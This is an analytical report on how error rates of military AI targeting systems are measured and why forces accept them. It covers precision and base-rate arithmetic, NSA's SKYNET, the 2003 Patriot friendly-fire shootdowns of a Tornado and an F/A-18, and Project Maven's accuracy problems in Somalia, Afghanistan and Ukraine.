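# Known Error Rates in Military AI: Why Armed Forces Accept Them and What Could Be Done

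## How error rates are measured in military targeting

An AI decision-support system is software that sorts data and gives people detections, rankings or recommendations, but leaves the formal decision to them. Armed forces use these systems to find, rank and check targets. All of them make mistakes, and some forces have kept using one when they knew, or could have found out, how often it was wrong. It is hard to discuss whether that was reasonable without first establishing what the error rate measures. For example, a system that wrongly flags only 1 percent of civilians can still produce a list on which a quarter of the names belong to civilians.

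*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists six functions of these systems. They take in many kinds of data, generate information for particular users, let users build their own displays and reports, automate some of the steps that carry out a decision, share one body of knowledge among many people, and pass information directly to older systems. The best-known American example is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. By early 2026, every US combatant command held licences for it.

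*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) keeps the term "decision support" for software that a person uses to make a decision, which excludes software that steers a missile in its last seconds. The term still covers very different products. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates systems that process intelligence, such as a program that translates and summarises intercepted Russian audio, from systems that nominate targets, such as Israel's Lavender, which scores individual people. Both kinds can make the same mistake, but a mistake on a list of proposed targets is much closer to a strike.

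### From detection to strike

US joint targeting doctrine (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) distinguishes deliberate targeting, which handles planned targets, from dynamic targeting, which mostly handles targets that turn up during operations. Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the "find" step, staff detect something that may be worth attacking. In the "fix" step, they point sensors at it until they have a precise location and a positive identification based on observed characteristics, such as its appearance or electronic emissions. Sensors then track it, and if they lose it, staff will probably have to fix it again. Most of the checks fall in the "target" step. Staff validate the target by confirming that it serves the commander's objectives and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Legal review is part of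 this validation. Staff also consult the no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected sites, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon, and ask the commander, or whoever else has the authority, to approve the engagement. After the strike, they assess whether the weapon hit and what it damaged.

Target vetting is the check aimed most directly at misidentification. It is optional and comes earlier, while staff are still developing a target. Intelligence agencies support it when a commander asks, for targets the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or of mixed civilian and military use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting everything because that would strain the agencies and take resources from the riskiest targets. The agencies' assessment does not restrict the commander's authority to strike. The collateral damage estimate cannot replace vetting,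 because it concerns harm around a target and does not test whether the target was correctly identified.

Faster targeting can reduce the checks further. Staff may know less about a dynamic target than about a planned one, and an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can find and engage a target with a much shorter approval process.

Software now touches nearly all of these steps. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how Maven handles them in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026). Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. Human analysts review the labels. When a user selects a target, the system proposes aircraft or other strike assets and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can send the order and watch the result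 on the same screen. Large language models, added later, can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action.

An early mistake can pass through the later stages of targeting uncorrected. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that a system which merges several analyses into one output may leave a person with nothing to do except approve or reject it. Defenders of the Israeli army describe a process with more human review. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan regard the output of tools such as Lavender as "very preliminary", with senior intelligence officers and legal advisers analysing it afterwards. Where such review takes place, the error rate of the strikes is not the same as that of the software. The size of the difference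 depends on the reviewers, who may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own evidence should raise doubt.

### One system, several error rates

Suppose, as an invented example, that a system examines 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters. It flags 90 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of the civilians.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
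| Fighters | 27,000 (true positives, TP) | 3,000 (false negatives, FN) | 30,000 |
| Civilians | 9,700 (false positives, FP) | 960,300 (true negatives, TN) | 970,000 |
| Total | 36,700 | 963,300 | 1,000,000 |

A false positive is something that the system flags as a target and that is not one. A false negative is a real target that it misses. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the two most common measures:

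$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of flagged people who really are fighters, here 27,000 out of 36,700, or about 74 percent. Recall is the share of fighters whom the system flags, here 90 percent. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a statistical paper on people who decide with and without algorithmic advice, adds four measures of error:

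$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{false negative rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN}$$

$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{FP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{misclassification rate} = \frac{FP+FN}{\text{all cases}}$$

For the invented system these come to 1 percent, 10 percent, 26 percent and 1.3 percent. All four correctly describe how often the system is wrong, so a spokesman could quote the 1 percent and a critic the 26 percent without either of them lying. An error rate therefore means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of. For instance, the Lieber Institute at West Point evidently takes the 10 percent error rate that journalists reported for Lavender as a share of the people Lavender flagged.

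The gap between 1 percent and 26 percent comes from the base rate, the share of real targets in everything the system examines. Here it is 3 percent. Civilians outnumber fighters by more than thirty to one, so a small fraction of the civilians is a large number next to the fighters. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

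If the same million people included only 3,000 fighters, the same system would flag 2,700 of them along with 9,970 civilians, so 79 percent of the people on its list would be civilians. To reach 90 percent precision in the original example, the system's makers would have to cut the false positive rate from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent.

*Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) examines the same problem in civilian engineering, using the example of software that looks for damaged structures in a city. If 5 percent of the structures are damaged and the software misses none of them, its false positive rate must be below 0.58 percent for nine in ten alarms to be genuine. With a false positive rate of 10 percent, nearly half the structures would have to be damaged for the alarms to be that reliable.

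The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced a far lower base rate when it tried to pick out couriers for militant groups from the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan. NSA's *SKYNET*, a set of slides from 2012 that the news site The Intercept published in 2015, puts the false alarm rate at 0.18 percent if the agency accepted missing half of the couriers. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated that this rate would mean about 99,000 people wrongly flagged. Some of the agency's tests gave a rate of only 0.008 percent, which would still mean about 4,400. The system apparently flagged Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, Ahmad Zaidan, whose reporting often took him to conflict areas.

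These figures are projections from a test, and a flag was not an order to strike. The analysts had only seven known couriers, whom they held out of the training data one at a time, and 100,000 randomly chosen phone users whom they assumed to be innocent. The false alarm rate is therefore based on far more data than the miss rate, which changes by 14 percentage points with a single extra hit or miss.

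### Moving the threshold

Most such systems produce a score rather than a yes or no, and somebody sets the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets and usually more false ones. The next table applies two more thresholds, also invented, to the same invented population.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as share of flagged | Overall accuracy |
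|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 18,000 | 970 | 5% | 98.7% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% | 98.7% |
| Low | 97% | 3% | 29,100 | 29,100 | 50% | 97.0% |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one adds 2,100 fighters and 19,400 civilians to the list, more than nine civilians for each additional fighter. A commander who asks for a longer list therefore gets additional people who are much more likely to be civilians than those already on it, and the average for the whole list partly conceals this.

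Only a better model reduces false alarms and misses at the same time. In a comparison table from the SKYNET slides (NSA, 2015), a simpler classifier raised false alarms on 20 percent of people, compared with 0.18 percent for the better one at the same 50 percent miss rate. Once a force has its model, however, it can adjust only the threshold.

The last column shows why a single accuracy figure is a poor guide. The high and middle thresholds have almost the same accuracy, but one puts ten times as many civilians on the list as the other. The low threshold scores 97.0 percent, the same as a system that flagged nobody, because 97 percent of the population are civilians. The accuracy of roughly 60 percent that Military Times gives for Maven, against 84 percent for human analysts, is also a single figure and does not separate missed objects from mislabelled ones.

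Choosing among the thresholds means deciding how bad each error is. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* does this with a weight, which can be written ℓ, for the harm of one false positive relative to one false negative:

$$\text{total harm} = \ell \times FP + FN$$

If the two errors count equally, the middle threshold is narrowly the best. If flagging a civilian is ten times worse than missing a fighter, the high threshold is clearly best, and if missing a fighter is ten times worse, the low threshold is clearly best. Test data cannot supply ℓ, because it is a judgement about lives. A force that has picked a threshold has made that judgement at least roughly, even if nobody wrote it down.

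An average error rate can also hide which groups are wrongly flagged most often. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, recommend breaking accuracy down by sub-population. Suppose that 50,000 of the invented civilians are police officers, guards and others who carry weapons legitimately, and that the system flags 10 percent of them, or 5,000 people. If it also flags 4,700 of the other 920,000 civilians, or about 0.5 percent, the overall rate is still 1 percent. The legitimately armed group would then be about 5 percent of the civilians but more than half of those wrongly flagged.

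Human review also changes the error rate. If reviewers discard 80 percent of the wrongly flagged civilians and 5 percent of the fighters, the civilian share of the middle-threshold list falls from 26 to 7 percent. If they discard only 20 percent of the civilians and the same 5 percent of the fighters, it falls to 23 percent. Finding out how much review helps requires measuring reviewers at work, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with West Point cadets, notes that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings.

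Some errors do not fit the table. In DASH, an experiment with AI that drafts courses of action for air operations, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the mistakes were subtle. For example, a plan might overlook which sensor suits the weather. Such a plan would not have worked as written, even though nobody had flagged a false target, and it takes some expertise to notice the problem.

### When conditions change

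Each of these rates describes a system in particular conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the conditions in which people use it. Probasco and colleagues illustrate it with software that identifies flooded buildings from overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily perform well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

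A US Air Force test shows how large the drop can be. Developers had trained an experimental target-recognition program on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. They then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, quoted in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence score was 90 percent. Simpson's figure was approximate and came without a sample size, so it is better evidence that such drops happen than of their usual size. The high confidence score is more troubling, because raising a confidence threshold does not remove wrong answers that score as high as right ones.

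Users sometimes notice when a system's performance declines. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps saw an algorithm perform worse as the weather shifted and worked with its developers to improve it. These soldiers had unusually close contact with the engineers. Enemy deception is another cause of drift in war, and one that mostly doesn't affect civilian software. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) expects it to make training data obsolete quickly.

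The base rate can also shift, which is easy to overlook because the model itself behaves the same way. Developers often need many examples of both fighters and civilians, so a test set might contain equal numbers of each. With 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate, the invented system would have a precision of 99 percent on that test set. In the population where 3 percent are fighters, its precision would be 74 percent, and this is the figure that applies to the list a targeting officer would see.

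### What a force can know about its errors

A force that uses an imperfect system may be in one of three situations.

- **The error rate is known and accepted.** Somebody checked the outputs, obtained a figure, and a person with authority allowed the system's use anyway. The argument is then about that person's judgement: what the figure was a share of, what checks followed, and what the alternative was.
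- **The error rate is measurable but unmeasured.** The outputs exist and people could check a sample of them, but nobody has done so, or nobody has passed the result to those who decide.
- **The error rate was measured under other conditions.** A figure exists, perhaps an honest and careful one, for a different place, sensor, season, enemy or use.

Even if the software stays the same, a change in the weather or the front line can leave a force with an error rate that was measured under different conditions from those it now faces.

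Staff can estimate precision fairly quickly by drawing 200 flagged cases at random and having people check them against independent evidence. If 20 prove wrong, the error rate is about 10 percent, give or take 4 points. However, independent evidence may be scarce in war, and the checks take up analysts' time. Recall is much harder to measure because the missed targets are among all the people the system did not flag. In the invented example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged people would contain about three fighters, too few for a reliable estimate. Forces are therefore likely to know more about their false positives than their false negatives, if they measure either. The routine assessment after a strike is not enough to measure these errors, because its first task is to establish whether the weapon hit and how much damage it did, and a direct hit on the wrong building can pass that test.

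Commanders have long faced pressure to act despite the risk of error, and software has increased some of that pressure. One source is fear of a rival. An Australian defence paper quoted by Probasco and colleagues expects adversaries who adopt such technology to decide much faster. Another is danger to a commander's own forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to weigh the risk to civilians against the danger of not engaging an urgent target and the harm that friendly troops might then suffer. They also say a commander in a major campaign may accept more risk to civilians in order to strike weapons of mass destruction quickly. The third is demand for more targets. Probasco reports that US Army leaders hope to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven, including decisions to dismiss a target, and CSIS credits the system with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets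 in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Working at that pace gives a force a reason to lower the threshold for flagging a target and less time to check each one. CSET sees a particular danger of over-reliance in extreme situations, when commanders tolerate more risk. Peacetime tests are also least likely to have reproduced those situations.

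## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries mistook two allied aircraft for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three aircrew. Patriot's computer applied criteria programmed by people rather than using machine learning. In one mode it could fire without a further human decision, so it did more than support human decisions. Few failures of military automation have such a full public record. British and American investigators examined both shootdowns, and an Army psychologist traced the faults back through two decades of tests.

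### How Patriot classified and engaged targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van where two soldiers watch screens. The computer sorts radar tracks into aircraft and kinds of missile. It classifies a track as a hostile missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The screen shows the classification as a symbol, and the crew has to call up more data to see the track's speed.

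Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that an engineer at the manufacturer told him the automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for people to handle each step.

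Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon operational testing, asked in 2003 why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war. The crews did not think they were shooting at aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no air defence role, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

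### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as the pilot began to descend, and the battery's screen showed one coming straight at the battery's crew. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The Patriot missile killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

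The British inquiry found several causes. The criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have reflected what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the engagement. The battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poorer picture of the airspace. The planners of the return routes had not taken the Patriot positions into account.

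The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, puts the time available at less than 10 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army site, gives three minutes from classification to destruction, which includes the interceptor's flight. The inquiry's figure is probably the most reliable for the decision itself, because the investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

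### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until someone returned them to ready. Before the next shootdown, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto the jet, but nobody was hurt. The battery's crew had taken cover and left the system in automatic mode, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

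On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's findings. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported the jet as an Iraqi missile to its command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident, although they were hardly independent because they came from the same kind of system. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed White.

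Hawley describes the last step differently. In his account, the officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

The origin of the missile track is also uncertain. Hawley's 2007 review describes the jet as misclassified, while his 2017 account attributes the track to radar interference and suggests that the interceptor looked for a nonexistent missile, then found White's aircraft with its own seeker. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longstanding critic of Patriot, suggested in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars tracking one aircraft can produce a false missile track. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reported that none of the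 battalion's data recorders was working, which would make the question hard to settle.

Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, also described a near miss that night, relying on unnamed sources. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed White's lead aircraft as a missile. The officers there had orders to launch, but they were farther from the apparent threat, had time to examine the flight data, and held fire. The crew that shot down White could in principle have checked the target's speed in the same way, but the missiles launched before anyone did. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, therefore go too far in saying the Defense Science Board found that operators had no way to question the system. The published summary says only that the operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to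 trust the software.

### What was known before the war

Friendly-fire problems had appeared in exercises for 15 years. UPI (2003) reported that when friendly jets strayed into missile zones in a 1988 exercise, Patriot batteries "fired on" them 50 percent of the time with radio and IFF signals jammed, and 6 percent of the time with IFF working. The National Research Council later called the simulated friendly fire "unacceptably high" in a 1993 test in which Patriot and other air defences shared crowded airspace with friendly aircraft. According to CBS News, the military confirmed further problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002.

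Several faults contributed to these results, including unreliable IFF and misclassified tracks, and both had appeared before the war. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly in Iraq. It called this "not exactly a surprise" after many training exercises and said it was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Hawley, whose team read documents from the official inquiries, writes that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's engagement logic could misclassify tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the information did not reach operator training. Hawley does not give the misclassification rate.

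There were also warnings in the Gulf before the invasion. In Kuwait, Riggs saw false missile tracks and friendly aircraft displayed as missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer wrote daily reports on the false tracks, which he said went to higher command. A Patriot unit in Jordan had similar problems. The U.S. Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) confirms that Patriot sites in the region did not share what they knew about such anomalies.

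Testers and developers knew that Patriot misclassified tracks, and some officers in Kuwait had seen friendly aircraft appear as missiles. But White's father said that his son and fellow pilots had no warning of this until the Tornado was shot down.

### Why there was no fix

In Hawley's two accounts, each group had a reason to leave the problem to another. The published inquiries do not name any official who looked at an error rate and decided to accept it.

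The Patriot's apparent success in 1991 had made the Army overconfident. The Pentagon first claimed that Patriots had shot down 41 of the 42 Scuds they targeted, but UPI notes that congressional auditors later put the rate closer to 9 percent. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against reliance on automatic mode, but says he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. The Army later reduced both crew experience and the amount of training.

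Developers assumed that operators would compensate for classification errors while they kept looking for technical solutions, but nobody tested that assumption. When tests did reveal problems with how people used Patriot, officials tended to call them training issues and postpone them, and most were never resolved. The Army's procedures made this easy. Programme managers had to produce a plan for correcting equipment faults, but the evaluators believed they had no authority to demand one from the commands responsible for training.

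Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised routines more than judgement, which made automation bias more likely. The Army's inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for soldiers so poorly trained to use it. Hawley had an interest in showing that his warning was right, but he also blames his own profession for failing to raise the alarm in later tests. The Defense Science Board also criticised the system's automatic operation and called for changes in training.

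Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and took no disciplinary action over the F/A-18 either. An Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the engagement. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

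### A missed missile or a friendly aircraft

The case for how the Army used Patriot rests on the missiles it intercepted. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts nine interceptions in nine attempts and argues that they undoubtedly saved many lives. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and agreed that no attacking ballistic missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Commanders credited the first interception with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. Crews had also heard intelligence briefings that predicted chemical warheads. A single missed missile could have killed far more people than the two shootdowns did.

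However, nine missiles are too few to establish how often Patriot would miss. A system that missed one in ten would still stop all nine about 39 percent of the time.

US Patriot batteries carried out 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent were wrong. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which works out to one shootdown for roughly every 20,000. The 18 percent rate shows how far a crew could trust an engagement, while the low rate per sortie explains how an error that killed people could seem negligible. Friendly sorties outnumbered the missiles engaged by more than 4,000 to one. The Defense Science Board considered automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks but not for these conditions.

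UPI describes a simulation from the mid-1990s in which waiting 60 seconds before firing reduced friendly fire by 86 percent without letting any more hostile aircraft through. Friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile ones did so for at least 90, so waiting helped to tell them apart. That result does not apply to ballistic missiles, which may leave only seconds to respond. But loading the missing IFF codes or passing on the reports from Jordan would not have delayed firing, so those failures are harder to defend as a consequence of having to stop missiles.

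After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively made Patriot unusable, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask for permission. Patriots launched no more missiles in that war, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles after the order.

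### What changed afterwards

The Army improved the classification software and added satellite radios to give battalions a better picture of the airspace. The British inquiry's recommendations led to work on the Tornado's IFF, including a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control, working IFF and safe return corridors for aircraft.

Better software alone did not solve the problem. When the Army tested a major upgrade a few years after the war, simulated friendly fire and the conditions that produced it were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The evaluators of human performance came under enormous pressure to support a conditional release of the upgrade, with fixes promised for later. The release request mostly left out the problems with training and operator performance.

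By 2017, Hawley saw real progress in the Army's acceptance that Patriot could be wrong. The Army had added oversight of engagement decisions, and trainees practised situations like those of 2003 and learned how to question a classification. But training was not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, the same kinds of incidents still occurred, especially when crews faced unscripted events they had not trained for.

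## Project Maven from 2017 to 2024

The US Army was slow to fix the faults that its tests kept revealing in Patriot. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced Maven Smart System, set out instead to put image-recognition software into operations while it was still unreliable and improve it there. Much of the public record comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Kraus (2026), who reviewed the book for the legal site Lawfare in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that it draws on hundreds of interviews. The programme has a classified budget and is exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests, so few of its accuracy figures are backed by a public document.

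### Eight months to field it

By 2017, American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, Manson describes five people watching drone feeds all day and still missing a lot. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, approved Project Maven in April 2017 so that software could pick out objects in the footage, and wanted it in the field by the end of the year. Work was thinking mainly of a future war with China, but the data came from places where the drones were flying, such as Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan.

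Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran the programme until late 2021. According to Manson's book excerpt, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, officials presented it as an aid to intelligence analysis, but Cukor and his backers meant from the start to use it for targeting. One of Cukor's most controversial decisions was to push for using "minimally tested systems in hot wars". In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson says Cukor told the team not to break the law but was less concerned about breaking policy.

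The team had neither good data nor a reliable way to measure errors. It could not use the several years of drone footage that the military had stored. Service members who volunteered to label images did so inconsistently, and some scrawled expletives on the pictures when they got fed up. Cukor knew that the software was not ready. Manson told The Wire China, a news magazine, that the team struggled to say whether an algorithm was better or worse than a person, partly because it had no baseline for people.

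### Flickering detections in Somalia

In December 2017 the software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed. Someone on the team knew a commander there, which mattered because the military services were resisting the project elsewhere. Manson told Hendrix that another reason for choosing Somalia was that a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. A mistake in Somalia would therefore have caused less trouble for the programme, though not necessarily less harm to Somalis.

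The first algorithms examined the video one frame at a time, so the software might recognise a truck in one frame and miss it in the next, which made its marks flash on and off. It also marked nearly everything in view and labelled some clouds as flying school buses, according to The Economist's review of the book, *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026). The operators found this distracting and soon disconnected the software.

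Maven then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside the operators. This person, in effect free labour for the unit, persuaded them to try again and to help adjust the display. One decision was whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a filled blob. A blob could cover anything carried on the shoulder, and analysts needed to see whether it was a weapon.

The software won over its first users during a live raid, when it detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. It even impressed a Maven staff member who had expected it to fail. Kraus notes, however, that more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong, a precision below 50 percent. Operators understandably accepted this, because an analyst can dismiss a false detection in a moment, while an armed person whom everyone misses could kill American soldiers.

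Public reports were more favourable. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reported that a week after combat trials began in the Middle East, the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Manson's book puts the first models below 30 percent in new terrain and at times below 10 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an article in The Intercept. Both accounts may be right, since they could describe different places and measures. For example, it is easier for the software to name an object correctly once it has found it than to find it among trees and shadows. But an official who had seen only the 80 percent figure would have expected far fewer mistakes than the operators at Baledogle were seeing.

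### From desert to jungle and snow

In 2018 the algorithms were still labelling trees as people and rocks as buildings in Afghanistan, but they improved with use there. According to The Economist's review, by the time they had a success rate of 70 percent in Afghanistan, the same models had a rate of only 30 percent in the Philippines. Manson gave The Wire China a figure of "30 percent accuracy or lower".

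This is called distribution shift. A computer-vision model learns from labelled examples which image patterns tend to appear with a person or a truck, and those patterns can include contrast with the background. People in Afghanistan walked across dusty yellow ground, while people in the Philippines walked in front of thick green jungle. The objects themselves also looked different.

The same thing happened after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had been testing Maven Smart System for targeting since 2020, sent people to Europe to help set up a targeting cell. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow and had trouble with Russian tanks. They also could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so they could not help assess damage after a strike. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent.

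The team responded by collecting more satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asked Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers to retrain their algorithms overnight. A single algorithm could need 10,000 accurately labelled images. During 2021 and 2022, Maven cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. The scores recovered, but Manson points out that this took time. A force that relies on such software to start a war quickly may therefore have the worst version of it in the opening days.

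By May 2022 the Corps was frequently sending Ukraine what it called "points of interest", each typically with a slightly imprecise location, an elevation and a time. The Corps avoided the word "target", which would have implied that the United States was fighting Russia directly. Kraus reports that the Corps shared 70 points on some days and 267 on its busiest day, but these totals do not show how many were real targets. Ukrainian forces decided whether to fire, so there was at least one more check between a detection and a strike.

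### What the 60 percent figure measured

The best-known figure for Maven's accuracy comes from Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg article. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60 percent and could drop to 30 percent on a snowy day. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, applies the comparison to "objects" rather than just tanks and adds that the training data came mostly from deserts.

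The wording suggests a measure close to recall, the share of real tanks that each side recognised. That measure leaves out false positives. According to The Economist's review, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine.

Together the two figures help explain why a commander might prefer the software even though it is less accurate. Suppose that 100 tanks are spread evenly over 1,000 square kilometres, and that analysts have time to examine only a tenth of the images. At 84 percent accuracy, they would find about eight tanks. Software that examined all the images would find 60, but at the reported rate it would also produce 10,000 false detections, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its marks would be a tank. The software's two rates come from different reports and perhaps from different versions. Still, a unit using it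 would have to raise the detection threshold and lose some of the 60 tanks, or find a quick way to discard most of the marks. Human reviewers can remove false detections, but they cannot recover the 40 missed tanks unless someone also looks at the unmarked images.

In March 2026, a Military Times article about the Iran war still gave the 60 percent figure in the present tense. That figure is not a reliable measure of the system in use by then. Developers had worked with the 18th Airborne Corps in 90-day cycles of development and testing, and could replace an algorithm or its supplier. By March 2026 the platform took in 179 data feeds, according to Bateman and Manson, and included large language models. Its accuracy might have been well above 60 percent for tanks in a desert and below 60 percent for objects that were rare in its training data.

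The gain in labour was much larger than the loss in accuracy. Probasco reports that the Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The Corps needed about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in 2003. However, it did so in exercises, where units fired at practice targets, and its leaders assessed the efficiency of targeting. Much of the saving probably came from software that passed requests and approvals along the chain of command, which does not require a computer to recognise a tank. The comparison therefore does not show that a force must accept 60 percent accuracy to save the labour of 2,000 people.

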